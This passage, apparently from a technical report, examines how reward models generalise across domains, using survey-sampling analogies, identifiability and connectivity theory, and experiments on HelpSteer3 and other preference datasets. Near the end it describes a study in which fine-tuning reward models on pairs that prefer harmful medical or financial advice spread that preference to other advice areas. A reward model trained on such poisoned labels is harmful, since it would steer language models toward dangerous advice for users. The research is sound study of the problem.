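An annotator is both a respondent and a measuring instrument. If annotators prefer brief answers and the eventual users prefer long ones, the wrong people labeled the dataset. A measurement error occurs when annotators choose a dangerous drug dose because they don't know the safe one, and recruiting a more representative set of non-experts won't fix it. Measurement problems can also vary by domain. Eckman and colleagues describe a study in which labelers could mark themselves as uncertain. The labelers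 did so more often for some genres of text, and the model trained on their labels did poorly on the same genres.

The stage at which a comparison drops out affects what a developer can find out later. *The Undercoverage–Nonresponse Tradeoff* describes full coverage as giving every member of the target population a known, positive chance of selection, and full response as getting every selected member to take part. The unsafe prompts missing from HelpSteer3-Preference are a coverage problem, whereas the loss of pairs on which annotators disagreed is closer to nonresponse, because it came after annotation. The team could count the discarded pairs by topic to see which subjects lost the most, but it has no such record for prompts that never entered the pool.

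### Absent domains and rare ones

A developer's options depend heavily on whether a domain is rare or absent. A rare domain has some chance of entering the data. If every part of the target population has such a chance, statisticians call this overlap (or "positivity"). In HelpSteer3-Preference, the programming language R is rare, while very long conversations are absent because the team excluded them.

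In a rare domain, the main difficulty is noise. If a reward model gets 62 of 100 test comparisons right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 72%. With 2,500 comparisons, the uncertainty falls to about two points either way. More data of the same kind helps here, although it is an expensive way to get more R. Weighting can also restore a rare domain's share. In the earlier example, the neglected domains appeared at a quarter of the normal rate, so counting each of their comparisons four times brings the estimate back to 76.4%.

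Weighting can correct for an underrepresented domain but not an absent one, because an absent domain has no examples to weight. Sarig and colleagues compare the problem of an absent domain to surveying only the United States to learn about North America. However much else researchers know about their respondents, they probably can't make them represent Canadians. *Data integration of non-probability and probability samples with deterministic predictive mean matching* (2024) separates the two situations in simulations. A standard model-based correction did well when units were missing only because of random selection, which the paper attributes to the overlap that remained.

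Uruguay's statisticians ran into the same limit when they tried to repair their census. Government records let them add about 350,000 missing people to the count, with their sex, age and approximate location, but not their education or housing conditions. The office also tried filling in absent households by copying the answers of similar households it had counted. Ferreira and Goyeneche report that this hardly changed the results, because the copies resembled the people already counted. Similarly, a developer can use statistics on chatbot use to work out how many health questions a dataset lacks, but not which answers people would have preferred. Paraphrasing the health comparisons already in the dataset would add little new information, just as copying households did.

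Developers may not know which situation they are in. Suppose one prompt in 20,000 in a pool is about pensions. A random draw of 40,000 prompts would contain two on average, but about 13% of such draws would contain none. A dataset with no pension prompts could therefore come from a pool that has some, and the developer can only find out by checking the pool and the filtering rules. The answer also depends on how finely the developer divides the domains. A dataset may cover medicine well but have no prompts about children's doses, and if the categories are narrow enough, every dataset will have empty ones.

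### Measuring a reward model and training one

The coverage formula is exact when used to evaluate a reward model, because pairwise accuracy is a share of a population, just as a vaccination rate is. The formula requires no assumptions about how the reward model works or what it learned.

Developers often test a model on a random part of the dataset that they set aside, but this can't detect the bias because the test data has the same gaps as the training data. In *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics*, Puts, Salgado and Daas (2024) explain that this checks only internal validity, meaning whether the model learned the relationships in its own dataset. To find out whether the model works in other domains, a developer needs comparisons from those domains.

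As Eckman and colleagues put it, a survey estimates a proportion in a population, whereas people collect training labels so that a model can learn patterns and predict the labels of new cases. Puts and colleagues trace the distinction to the statistician W. Edwards Deming, who imagined a machine that makes bolts and packs them in boxes. Inspectors can count the defective bolts in a box by checking every one, but the whole box is still only a sample for estimating how often the machine makes a defective bolt. A reward model has to deal with the second kind of problem, because its users keep writing new prompts.

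A model can sometimes get these new cases right without having seen any like them. Suppose a taxi costs €3 plus €2 per kilometre. City trips average 4 km and €11, while airport trips, a fifth of the total, average 24 km and €51. A survey of only city trips would put the average fare at €11, when it is €19. But someone who works out the pricing rule from the city trips can predict the airport fares perfectly. The prediction fails if the airport has a flat fare of €40, which the city data wouldn't show.

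Reinhart and Tibshirani stress that Meng's identity concerns only the error of an average, and that their vaccine survey had other purposes. When they used it to rank the states by vaccination rate in late March 2021, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to do as well. By summer it would have needed 15,000 to 20,000. The survey overestimated vaccination everywhere, but an error of similar size in every state has little effect on a ranking. A reward model also has to rank responses, and only the differences between scores count, so the errors that matter are those that favour one response over the other.

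Training a reward model is also more demanding than estimating an average in a survey, where an overestimate in one group can cancel an underestimate in another. A reward model that overrates long answers in medicine and short ones in fiction will score answers wrongly in both domains.

In the worked example, the reward model's accuracy in the uncovered domains was 62%, well below 80% but above the 50% expected from guessing. Some of what it learned from the covered domains must therefore have transferred. The coverage formula takes the 62% as an input, so it can't predict that figure. Predicting it would require knowing what the covered and uncovered domains have in common.

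## What can comparisons in one domain reveal about another?

Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so they never choose between an answer about cooking and an answer about tax. A reward model can learn something about tax from cooking comparisons only if its developer assumes that good answers in both domains have something in common.

### A separate score for every response

Suppose a developer gave every possible response its own score and let training adjust each score independently. If annotators had never judged an answer about tax, its score could be 3, −3 or 300 without affecting the training loss, and a million more comparisons about cooking would not help determine it.

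Estimating a separate score for each response would work badly even within the dataset. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward models with the ranking of chatbots on LMArena. The site had more than 1.7 million votes on 130 chatbots, or over 26,000 comparisons per chatbot, which is plenty for estimating 130 scores. In a preference dataset, each response usually appears in only one comparison, so there are about half as many comparisons as scores. Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N random comparisons. For the roughly 81,000 responses in HelpSteer3-Preference, N log N is about 915,000, but the dataset has only 40,476 comparisons.

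Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) point out in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that separate scores also need a chain of comparisons to link them. If annotators compare A with B and C with D, the data don't show how A ranks against C until someone compares, say, B with C. Responses to a new prompt have no such links because no one has compared them.

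Other kinds of learning have the same problem. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that many rewards fit the same training environment equally well. These rewards can take any value wherever a new environment works differently. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) take it as clear that success in a new domain depends on how similar it is to the original one. Their paper, *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studies what learning requires us to assume about the relationship between the two domains.

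Reward modeling is based on the assumption that scores depend on features of the prompt and response. Sun and colleagues compare this to how sports analysts can estimate a new team's strength from its line-up or funding before its first match. Similarly, if a reward model learns how much weight to give correctness from comparisons of cooking answers, it can apply that weight to tax answers it has never seen.

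### An example with two features

Consider a reward with only two features, correctness and length, where the true weights are 2 and 0.5:

r = 2 × correctness + 0.5 × length

Liu and colleagues note that fitting such a reward is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features, because only differences between scores matter.

Suppose the two responses in every source pair are equally correct and differ only in length. With enough data, training will recover the length weight of 0.5. The correctness weight is always multiplied by a difference of zero, so 2, 0 and −7 all fit equally well. Developers often add a small penalty on large weights, which favours the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Here that fit has a correctness weight of 0 and a length weight of 0.5.

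If the better answer in a target pair is more correct by 1 and shorter by 1, its true advantage is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so 82% of people would choose it. The fitted model gives it an advantage of −0.5 and predicts that 38% would. The model ranks this pair wrongly even though it predicts the source comparisons perfectly.

Suppose instead that longer answers in the source are always more correct by the same amount. Any two weights that add up to 2.5 then fit the data. The smallest-norm fit, (1.25, 1.25), predicts 50% for the target pair. The weights (2.5, 0) predict 92% and (0, 2.5) predict 8%, but the source comparisons can't show which prediction is right.

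| How source pairs differ | What the source determines | Smallest-norm fit (correctness, length) | Prediction for the target pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | The length weight | (0, 0.5) | 38% |
| Correctness and length together | The sum of the weights | (1.25, 1.25) | 50% |
| Correctness and length independently | Both weights | (2, 0.5) | 82% |

In the last row, the reward model ranks the target pair correctly without any comparisons from the target domain. For example, the source comparisons could all be about cooking and the target pair about taxes. This works only if the model represents correctness the same way in both domains and people give correctness the same weight in both.

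A real reward model has thousands of unnamed features, and its weights don't begin at zero because it starts from a pretrained language model. When the comparisons don't determine a weight, its final value depends heavily on its starting value.

### Features that almost always occur together

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, state the general conditions for this kind of transfer. Requiring overlap between whole prompts and responses is unrealistic for text, so they use a weaker condition, "latent positivity", which requires every combination of features to have some chance of appearing. The features must also capture everything that affects people's preferences. If both conditions hold, a reward model can judge a new pair from earlier pairs with the same features.

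Topics can easily break the condition. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of work-related prompts, which tend to get formal answers. If the data contains almost no informal answers to these prompts, it can't show whether people would like such answers.

They tested a milder form of the problem on real text from UltraFeedback, which rates each response on truthfulness and instruction following. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness rating plus three quarters of the instruction rating, and the response with the higher reward won each pair. They built training sets in which the two ratings were correlated to different degrees. One test used new pairs with the same correlation as the training set, and another used pairs with a negative correlation, where the more truthful response tended to follow instructions less well.

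| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy falls by less than two points on similar data, so a developer who tested only on that data might not notice a problem, but it falls by almost seven points on the shifted pairs. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so the third row is close to what developers actually have. A formula generates the labels, so the experiment shows the effect of correlated features without disagreement between people.

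A topic can also come with its own standard of judgement. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged helpfulness on ordinary requests and harmlessness on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version with added artificial labels, which let them also test helpfulness on the provocative prompts and harmlessness on the ordinary ones. They told the reward model which standard to apply. When each standard appeared with only one kind of prompt during training, accuracy on the swapped combinations was just under 55% for all three model designs, but it rose when the training data included some of those combinations.

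### Which differences the data cover

With thousands of features, nobody can check every combination by hand. Zhu and colleagues summarise what a dataset covers in a covariance matrix:

Σ = (1/n) × the sum of z zᵀ over all n comparisons

Here z is the list of differences between the two responses' features. In the two-feature example, Σ contains the averages of the squared difference in correctness, the squared difference in length, and the product of the two differences.

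Let e be the error in the fitted weights. Then eᵀΣe is the average squared error in the predicted score differences across the dataset's own pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ and leaving out a small correction term,

eᵀΣe ≤ C × (p + log(1/δ)) / (γ² × n)

where p is the number of features and C is a constant. The number γ is small when scores can lie very far apart, because near-unanimous choices reveal little about the size of a gap. Doubling the number of comparisons roughly halves the bound.

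The bound limits errors only in directions in which the compared responses differ. In the example where source pairs differ only in length, the fitted weights are (0, 0.5) and the error is e = (−2, 0). Because the pairs never differ in correctness, eᵀΣe is zero even though the correctness weight is off by 2. eᵀΣe is also zero for the fit of (1.25, 1.25).

For a target pair with feature differences z, the squared error in the score difference is at most eᵀΣe multiplied by zᵀΣ⁻¹z. The multiplier zᵀΣ⁻¹z is large when the target pair differs in a way that source pairs rarely do. For example, if the differences in correctness and length each have variance 1 in the source, the multiplier for a target pair with a correctness difference of 1 and a length difference of −1 is 2 when the two features are uncorrelated and 20 when their correlation is 0.9. A developer with the correlated data would need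 about ten times as many comparisons for the same guarantee, and no number of comparisons would provide it if the correlation were perfect.

This is more pressing in real models because they have thousands of features. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B. HelpSteer3-Preference has fewer than 100 comparisons about the programming language R, which can cover fewer than 100 of the larger model's 8,192 independent directions. A reward model of that size must therefore rely mostly on other comparisons or on pretraining to score R answers. The theory assumes fixed features, but developers usually adjust the whole network during training, which also changes the features.

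Zhu and colleagues also show how poor coverage can harm a language model trained on the scores. They construct a case with four possible responses in which choosing the highest-scoring one loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average, however large the dataset. A response can score highest because its score is too high, and large overestimates are more likely where comparisons are scarce. If the developer lowers each score according to its uncertainty, the loss shrinks as the dataset grows.

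*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) distinguishes two benefits of collecting more data. More comparisons can improve the fit on the source, while comparisons closer to what the trained language model will write can reduce the mismatch with the target. The paper doesn't show how a developer should divide a budget between these two aims.

### Connectivity

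Pukdee and colleagues combine source and target in a single number, which they call connectivity. Take any two reward models, f and g, that the chosen design allows. Measure how much they disagree about score differences in the source and how much they disagree in the target, then divide the first figure by the second. Connectivity is the smallest ratio that any two models can produce:

connectivity = minimum over f and g of E_source[(Δf − Δg)²] / E_target[(Δf − Δg)²]

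Δf is the difference between the scores f gives to the two responses in a pair, and E is an average. A connectivity of zero means two reward models can agree on every source comparison and still disagree in the target, so those comparisons can't show which model is right. If source pairs differ only in length, the models with weights (2, 0.5) and (0, 0.5) are an example.

For a linear reward, connectivity depends on the covariance matrices of the source and target. Suppose correctness and length each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9 in the source but −0.9 in the target. The variance in the direction (1, −1) is then 0.1 in the source and 1.9 in the target, so connectivity is about 0.05.

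Pukdee and colleagues use this number in a guarantee about accuracy. A reward model ranks a pair correctly if its error in the score difference is smaller than the true difference, which they call the margin. For any threshold k above zero, with high probability,

accuracy ≥ (share of target pairs with a margin of at least k) − D × complexity / (k² × connectivity)

D is a constant, and the complexity term grows with the model's flexibility and shrinks with more data. Suppose 90% of target pairs have a margin of at least 1, and D × complexity is 0.02. The guaranteed accuracy is then 88% (0.90 − 0.02) with a connectivity of 1, but 70% (0.90 − 0.20) with a connectivity of 0.1. The guarantee assumes that the same true reward applies in source and target, so it covers covariate shift but not preference shift.

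It is also a worst-case guarantee. In an artificial experiment with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues varied whether the rejected responses were mostly weak or mostly strong. Both extremes produced low connectivity and poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't always produce high accuracy. Low connectivity can also be harmless. If people didn't care about correctness, the source with pairs that differ only in length would produce a perfect reward model despite its connectivity of zero.

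### A test on four datasets

Pukdee and colleagues then tried the measure on real data. They took 10,000 pairs from each of HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF (a dataset about safety), SHP and UltraFeedback. For each dataset, they trained a linear reward on fixed features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on UltraFeedback pairs. The preference labels for the test pairs came from an existing Skywork reward model rather than from people.

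| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with the lowest connectivity did worst. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to the datasets' emphasis on safety, whereas UltraFeedback contains more general requests. But connectivity alone doesn't predict the ranking. SHP had the highest connectivity but came second. HH-RLHF had almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and scored slightly lower, although that gap is small enough to be noise.

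Pukdee and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's lead over SHP to its larger margins. This explanation fits the bound only loosely, because the table gives the margins of the fitted models, while the bound uses the true margins in the target.

Differences in what people prefer may be another reason. Connectivity depends on which responses annotators compared, not on which they chose. Reversing every choice in SHP would leave its connectivity at 15.1 but lower the linear reward's accuracy from 78.4% to about 21.6%. The choices in SHP come from Reddit votes, and Reddit readers' preferences may differ from the labels the Skywork model gave the test data. A developer could compute connectivity before paying for any labels in the target domain, but would still need some to detect such a mismatch.

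The absolute connectivity values also warrant caution. By the formula, a dataset tested on its own distribution has a connectivity of 1, but UltraFeedback's measured value was 0.0009. Sampling noise may explain part of the gap, since connectivity is a minimum over thousands of directions and is therefore sensitive to noise. The values are more useful for comparing datasets than as standalone measurements, but four datasets and one target provide limited evidence even for comparisons.

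Reward models trained on the safety datasets still had accuracies well above 50%, so plenty of what they learned from those comparisons applied to general requests. Other experiments have measured this transfer between many more domains.

### Domains that disagree

The problems discussed so far come from missing information, which better coverage could supply. But when preferences conflict between domains, a dataset's composition matters even with unlimited data from every domain.

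Suppose a dataset has two domains, and the two answers in every pair differ by one unit of length. In the first domain, which makes up 80% of the data, the longer answer is better by 1, so 73% of people choose it. In the second, it is worse by 1, so 27% choose it. A reward model with a single length weight has to fit the overall share, which is 0.8 × 73.1% + 0.2 × 26.9%, or 63.9%, so the weight is log(0.639 / 0.361), or about 0.57.

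The weight is positive, so the reward model scores the longer answer higher in every pair from the minority domain, where the shorter one is always better. More data with the same mix would only make the estimate of 0.57 more precise. Changing the mix would change the weight, to 0.89 if the majority domain made up 95% of the data and to zero with an even split. A weight of zero would not help the model rank answers in either domain.

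The developer could solve the problem by adding a second length feature that equals the length in the minority domain and zero elsewhere. The fitted weights would then be 1 for length in general and −2 for the extra feature, for a total of −1 in the minority domain. With enough data, the 80–20 split would no longer affect what the model learns, though it would still affect how precisely the model learns each rule from a limited dataset.

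Adding a feature for the topic alone wouldn't help, because it would add the same amount to both responses' scores. The topic has to change how another feature affects the score, as in an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, where summaries should be more concise than creative writing.

A large neural network can build such features by itself, but only if the prompt contains the relevant information. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that affects people's choices but isn't available to the reward model "hidden context". Its hypothetical example is a chatbot for college applicants whose customers mostly come from wealthy families. Most customers don't want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The poorer students who depend on that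 information ask the same questions as everyone else, so the prompt doesn't distinguish them.

### When no set of scores fits

Hidden context can lead to choices that no single set of scores can reproduce. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if every pair of responses is equally common in the data, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count. This measure, named after a voting rule, is a response's average chance of beating the others.

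For example, suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, while 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other two 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although most annotators prefer A to B. If the dataset had contained only A and B, the model would have scored A higher, even though the annotators' preferences were the same.

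*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that adding near-copies of an answer can also significantly change the fitted reward, even when the data represent people's preferences accurately. If many of a dataset's responses come from similar language models, those responses may have too much influence on how the reward model scores the others.

Comparisons don't determine the average of two groups' preferences, so averaging doesn't solve the problem. If A wins 60% of the time, both groups may prefer it by 0.4 points. Or one group may prefer A by 10 points and an equally large group may prefer B by 1.4, which also gives A 60% of the votes. A's average advantage is 0.4 points in the first case and 4.3 in the second. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no training method can recover the average reward for every possible population, even with unlimited comparisons.

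More data makes the result more stable. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on artificial choices that broke the Bradley-Terry assumption. As the dataset grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the scores converged on the best available compromise. But the predicted choice probabilities were still wrong by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points for a dataset of the same size that satisfied the assumption.

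### The cost of domain-specific features

A domain-specific feature can resolve a conflict, but if every domain has its own weights, comparisons from one domain have no effect on the weights for another. Giving every response its own score creates the same problem. Connectivity reflects this trade-off. Pukdee and colleagues note that a more flexible class of reward models can have lower connectivity than a simpler class it contains, but never higher.

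How the comparisons are arranged can partly make up for this. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) organised preference data in a tree structure. Their method won 65% of match-ups against baseline methods on average across three language tasks, and it needed less annotation. A better arrangement can make fuller use of the information that domains share, but it can't supply a preference that exists only in an unsampled domain.

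In the length example, suppose the developer includes the extra feature but has no comparisons from the minority domain. The majority comparisons fix the general length weight at 1 and leave the extra weight undetermined, so the smallest-norm fit sets it to zero. The reward model then predicts that 73% of people in the minority domain will choose the longer answer, but only 27% would.

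## How well do reward models judge domains they were not trained on?

Researchers can measure such errors directly by training a reward model on comparisons from some domains and testing it on others. But other things usually change along with the topic. The test responses may come from different language models, and different people, perhaps following different instructions, may have judged them.

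### Training on parts of HelpSteer3-Preference

Wang and colleagues ran this kind of experiment within a single dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as a Bradley-Terry reward model on different parts of the dataset and measured each version's pairwise accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

| Training comparisons | RM-Bench chat | RM-Bench maths | RM-Bench code | RM-Bench safety | RM-Bench overall | JudgeBench overall |
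|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 71.9% | 79.8% | 63.1% | 93.5% | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| STEM | 70.9% | 79.9% | 68.5% | 94.3% | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code | 67.3% | 71.4% | 65.5% | 89.8% | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Multilingual | 86.2% | 82.4% | 66.8% | 94.1% | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| General, STEM and Code | 75.4% | 84.5% | 69.3% | 90.4% | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| All four | 73.6% | 82.7% | 66.1% | 91.4% | 78.5% | 68.9% |

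The model trained only on code judged code poorly (65.5% on RM-Bench and 54.8% on JudgeBench), probably because its annotators also rewarded comments and style. RM-Bench takes its code problems from HumanEvalPack, whose solutions often lack comments. Removing the code comparisons from the full dataset raised RM-Bench code accuracy from 66.1% to 68.4%. Yet the code-only model judged 74.0% of JudgeBench's knowledge pairs correctly, more than any other Bradley-Terry model that Wang and colleagues tested.

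The reward model trained only on the multilingual comparisons, none of which are in English, scored highest on RM-Bench, an English test. Adding the other three parts (General, STEM and Code), about 32,000 more comparisons, lowered the score from 82.4% to 78.5%. The multilingual model's lead over the model trained on those three English parts came mainly from the chat category, but the English model was better at mathematics and code.

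### The effect of length

RM-Bench presents answers in concise, verbose and formatted versions. In its hard pairs, the worse answer is longer or has more formatting, such as headings and bold text. In its easy pairs, the better answer is the longer or more formatted one.

When both answers were concise, the English and multilingual models were about equally accurate, choosing the better answer in 84.6% and 84.7% of pairs. When only the worse answer was verbose, its length reduced the English model's accuracy far more, to 59.8%, compared with 78.3% for the multilingual model.

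Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data. Preferred responses were 19.4% longer than rejected ones in the Code part, 10.6% longer in STEM, 8.7% in General and 3.6% in Multilingual. The code model, whose data had the largest length gap, scored 94.0% on easy pairs and 52.2% on hard ones, while the multilingual model, whose data had the smallest gap, scored 86.5% and 80.0%.

Formatting doesn't fit this explanation as well. The gap in headings and bold text between preferred and rejected responses was largest in the Multilingual part, but formatting influenced the multilingual model less than the other model. A separate company also annotated the Multilingual part, with clearer instructions about which language a response should use, so length is a plausible but unproven explanation.

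The preference for length had large effects when Wang and colleagues used the scores to train a language model. Its answers on Arena Hard averaged 3,020 characters before this training, 10,203 after training with the English reward model, and 2,946 after training with the multilingual one. Preferred responses in the English comparisons averaged about 1,800 to 2,300 characters. Training with the English reward model had therefore moved the language model's answers well outside the range that the reward model had learned from, even on familiar topics.

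### Reward models that write before they score

A generative reward model writes a critique of the responses before scoring them. Wang and colleagues found that this type handled the mixed data better. Trained on all four parts, it scored 82.7% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, compared with 78.5% and 68.9% for the Bradley-Terry model. Adding the multilingual comparisons raised the generative model's JudgeBench score by 1.7 points but lowered the Bradley-Terry model's by 4.8.

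A critique may let the model apply different standards to different prompts, but this comparison doesn't establish that, because the generative models started from a 49B model that NVIDIA had already trained to reason. When Wang and colleagues started from the same 70B model as before, the generative version scored only 72.5% on RM-Bench and 53.4% on JudgeBench. Generative scoring also uses more than 100 times as much compute per answer, which makes it impractical for much of RLHF.

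Domains can interfere with each other in generative reward models too. *RM-OPD* (2026) trained one on three domains together, and its accuracy on ordinary chat, which was not one of the three, fell from 59.4% to 58.1%. Training a specialist model for each domain and then transferring their skills into one model raised accuracy to 61.0%. The differences are small, but they suggest that a dataset's composition matters less when each domain is first trained separately.

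### From one dataset to another

Two datasets usually differ more than two parts of the same dataset. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others with the same broad aim. For helpfulness, they used HelpSteer3-Preference, UltraFeedback and Anthropic Helpful, a part of HH-RLHF. For harmlessness, they used PKU-SafeRLHF, RAIL (which applies several responsible-AI criteria) and another part of HH-RLHF.

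The simplest results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct models trained on each helpfulness dataset's original labels:

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The HelpSteer3 model's accuracy was 18.4 points lower on Anthropic Helpful than on its own test data. Even the model trained on Anthropic Helpful reached only 72.6% there, so 6.7 of the 18.4 points come from a test that is harder or has noisier labels. The other 11.7 points come from training on a different dataset. Across all the dataset pairs and two families of models, Le and colleagues found that training on a different dataset lowered accuracy by an average of 5.2 points.

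This loss can't be attributed to topic, because the datasets also differ in response length and annotation method. Preferred responses average 389 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Individual people chose between two answers for Anthropic Helpful, several annotators graded each pair for HelpSteer3, and GPT-4 rated the answers for UltraFeedback. Le and colleagues acknowledge that prompts, response styles, annotation methods and standards may all change at once, and that their experiments can't separate the effects of each.

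### Anchoring a reward model to its pretrained state

Le and colleagues were mainly interested in whether a strong model can learn from a weaker one's labels. This stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small "teacher" on half of a dataset's original labels, had it label the other half, and trained a larger "student" on those new labels. They then compared student and teacher with three measures:

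- Raw gain is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on the source dataset.
- Out-of-distribution gain is the same difference on a target dataset.
- Net transfer is the out-of-distribution gain minus any accuracy the student lost, relative to the teacher, on the source.

Here are the results for a 1B Llama teacher and an 8B student, with HelpSteer3 as the source and Anthropic Helpful as the target:

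| Model | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Raw gain | Out-of-distribution gain | Net transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | | | |
| Ordinary student | 75.7% | 54.4% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| SEAM | 58.4% | 62.9% | −15.7 | 10.0 | −5.7 |
| ANCHOR | 77.6% | 61.2% | 3.6 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

SEAM is an existing method in which the strong model writes reasons and the weak model uses them to choose labels. It did best on the target but lost so much on the source that its net transfer was negative. A developer who needs a reward model only for prompts like those in Anthropic Helpful would still choose SEAM.

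ANCHOR is Le and colleagues' own method. They suspected that training on one dataset pulls a model's internal features towards that dataset, at the expense of features that would have been useful elsewhere. ANCHOR therefore keeps a frozen copy of the original model and adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = preference loss + λ × average squared distance from the frozen copy's features

The distance is computed over the last-layer features of the response tokens, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Le and colleagues chose λ = 0.0001 because stronger penalties kept the student from learning the preferences. They discard the frozen copy after training, so scoring takes no more compute than usual.

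ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons on the three measures. But when the 8B Llama student was trained on Anthropic Helpful and tested on HelpSteer3, ANCHOR scored 66.3%, below the ordinary student's 68.9%. It also failed with Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, where the anchored 8B student got only 56.8% of the target pairs right, compared with 59.4% for the 1.7B teacher. Changing the layer or the strength of the penalty didn't fix this.

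An 8B model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels got 58.4%, also below the teacher, so poor labels from the teacher can't explain the Qwen failure. SEAM reached 67.6% on the target even though it learned HelpSteer3's preferences badly. One explanation is preference shift, where the better a model learns what HelpSteer3's annotators liked, the worse it may predict choices between the much shorter answers in Anthropic Helpful. Preserving pretrained features can't resolve that kind of conflict between the two datasets' preferences.

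### Explicit and implicit reward models

An earlier study by Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, asked whether the way of learning preferences affects transfer. It compared ordinary ("explicit") reward models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO still implies a score for each response, based on how much more likely training has made it:

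implicit score = β × log(probability after training / probability before training)

where β is a constant. Lin and colleagues trained 2B and 7B models of both types on Arena votes, HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, then tested them on the same dataset and five others. On the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52.4% of runs, which is close to an even split. On the other datasets, it won 95.2% of the time, as Lin and colleagues report. For example, the two types of 2B model trained on HH-RLHF both got 70.8% on its test pairs, but elsewhere the explicit model averaged 64.1% and the implicit one 59.7%.

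Transfer between datasets was also uneven. A 2B explicit model trained on UltraFeedback predicted Arena votes as well as one trained on Arena votes (74.4% against 74.1%). The Arena-trained model got only 66.2% on UltraFeedback, compared with 77.7% for the model trained on it. UltraFeedback had about 15 times as many comparisons in this experiment, so its size may have helped as much as its variety.

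Two smaller tests came closer to changing one thing at a time. In the first, the same group of labelers judged summaries of Reddit posts for training and summaries of news articles for testing. In the second, the prompts and labeling procedure stayed the same, but Llama 3 models wrote new responses. The explicit reward model did better in both. These models are small by current standards, and Lin and colleagues didn't train on code or reasoning.

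### A harmful preference that spread

Preferences transferred well between topics in an experiment that kept the labeling rule fixed, although the dataset comparisons might suggest that they transfer poorly. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, started with two existing 8B reward models trained on 26 million comparisons. They trained each further on 1,000 pairs about medicine or finance, in which the preferred answer was plausible but harmful advice and the rejected answer was sound. Sound and harmful answers were similar in length and in how cautiously they were worded.

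Before this training, the Llama-based model scored the harmful answer higher in none of the 799 test pairs, which covered eight areas of advice. After training on the medical pairs, it scored the harmful answer higher in all of the home safety pairs, 97% of the law pairs and 55% of the relationship pairs. The version trained on financial pairs did so in at least 90% of test pairs in every area.

Researchers call this kind of spread "emergent misalignment", a term from earlier work on language models. Here the topic changed but the rule for choosing an answer did not. Puri and Prakash also used one language model to write the training pairs and another to write the test pairs, so the reward models couldn't simply rely on one model's writing habits.

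The preference spread less to open-ended questions. In pairs built around eight such questions, the medical version chose the harmful answer 17% of the time and the financial version 37%. The rates were 69% and 90% for a question about a husband, but 0% and 3% for one about historical figures. A preference learned from advice evidently transfers best to prompts that also ask for advice.

As a control, Puri and Prakash trained the model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was marked as better. That model chose harmful advice in 9.5% of the advice pairs, so extra training alone didn't reverse the preference for sound advice. But it did weaken that preference, shrinking the sound answer's average lead over the harmful one from 37 points to 3.

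Comparisons on one topic can thus determine a reward model's choices on many others. This is useful when the same preference is right for all of them. A developer who collects only medical comparisons may get a reward model that also rates legal advice accurately, but a bad labeling rule in the medical data may affect just as many other topics.

### Step-by-step reward models outside mathematics

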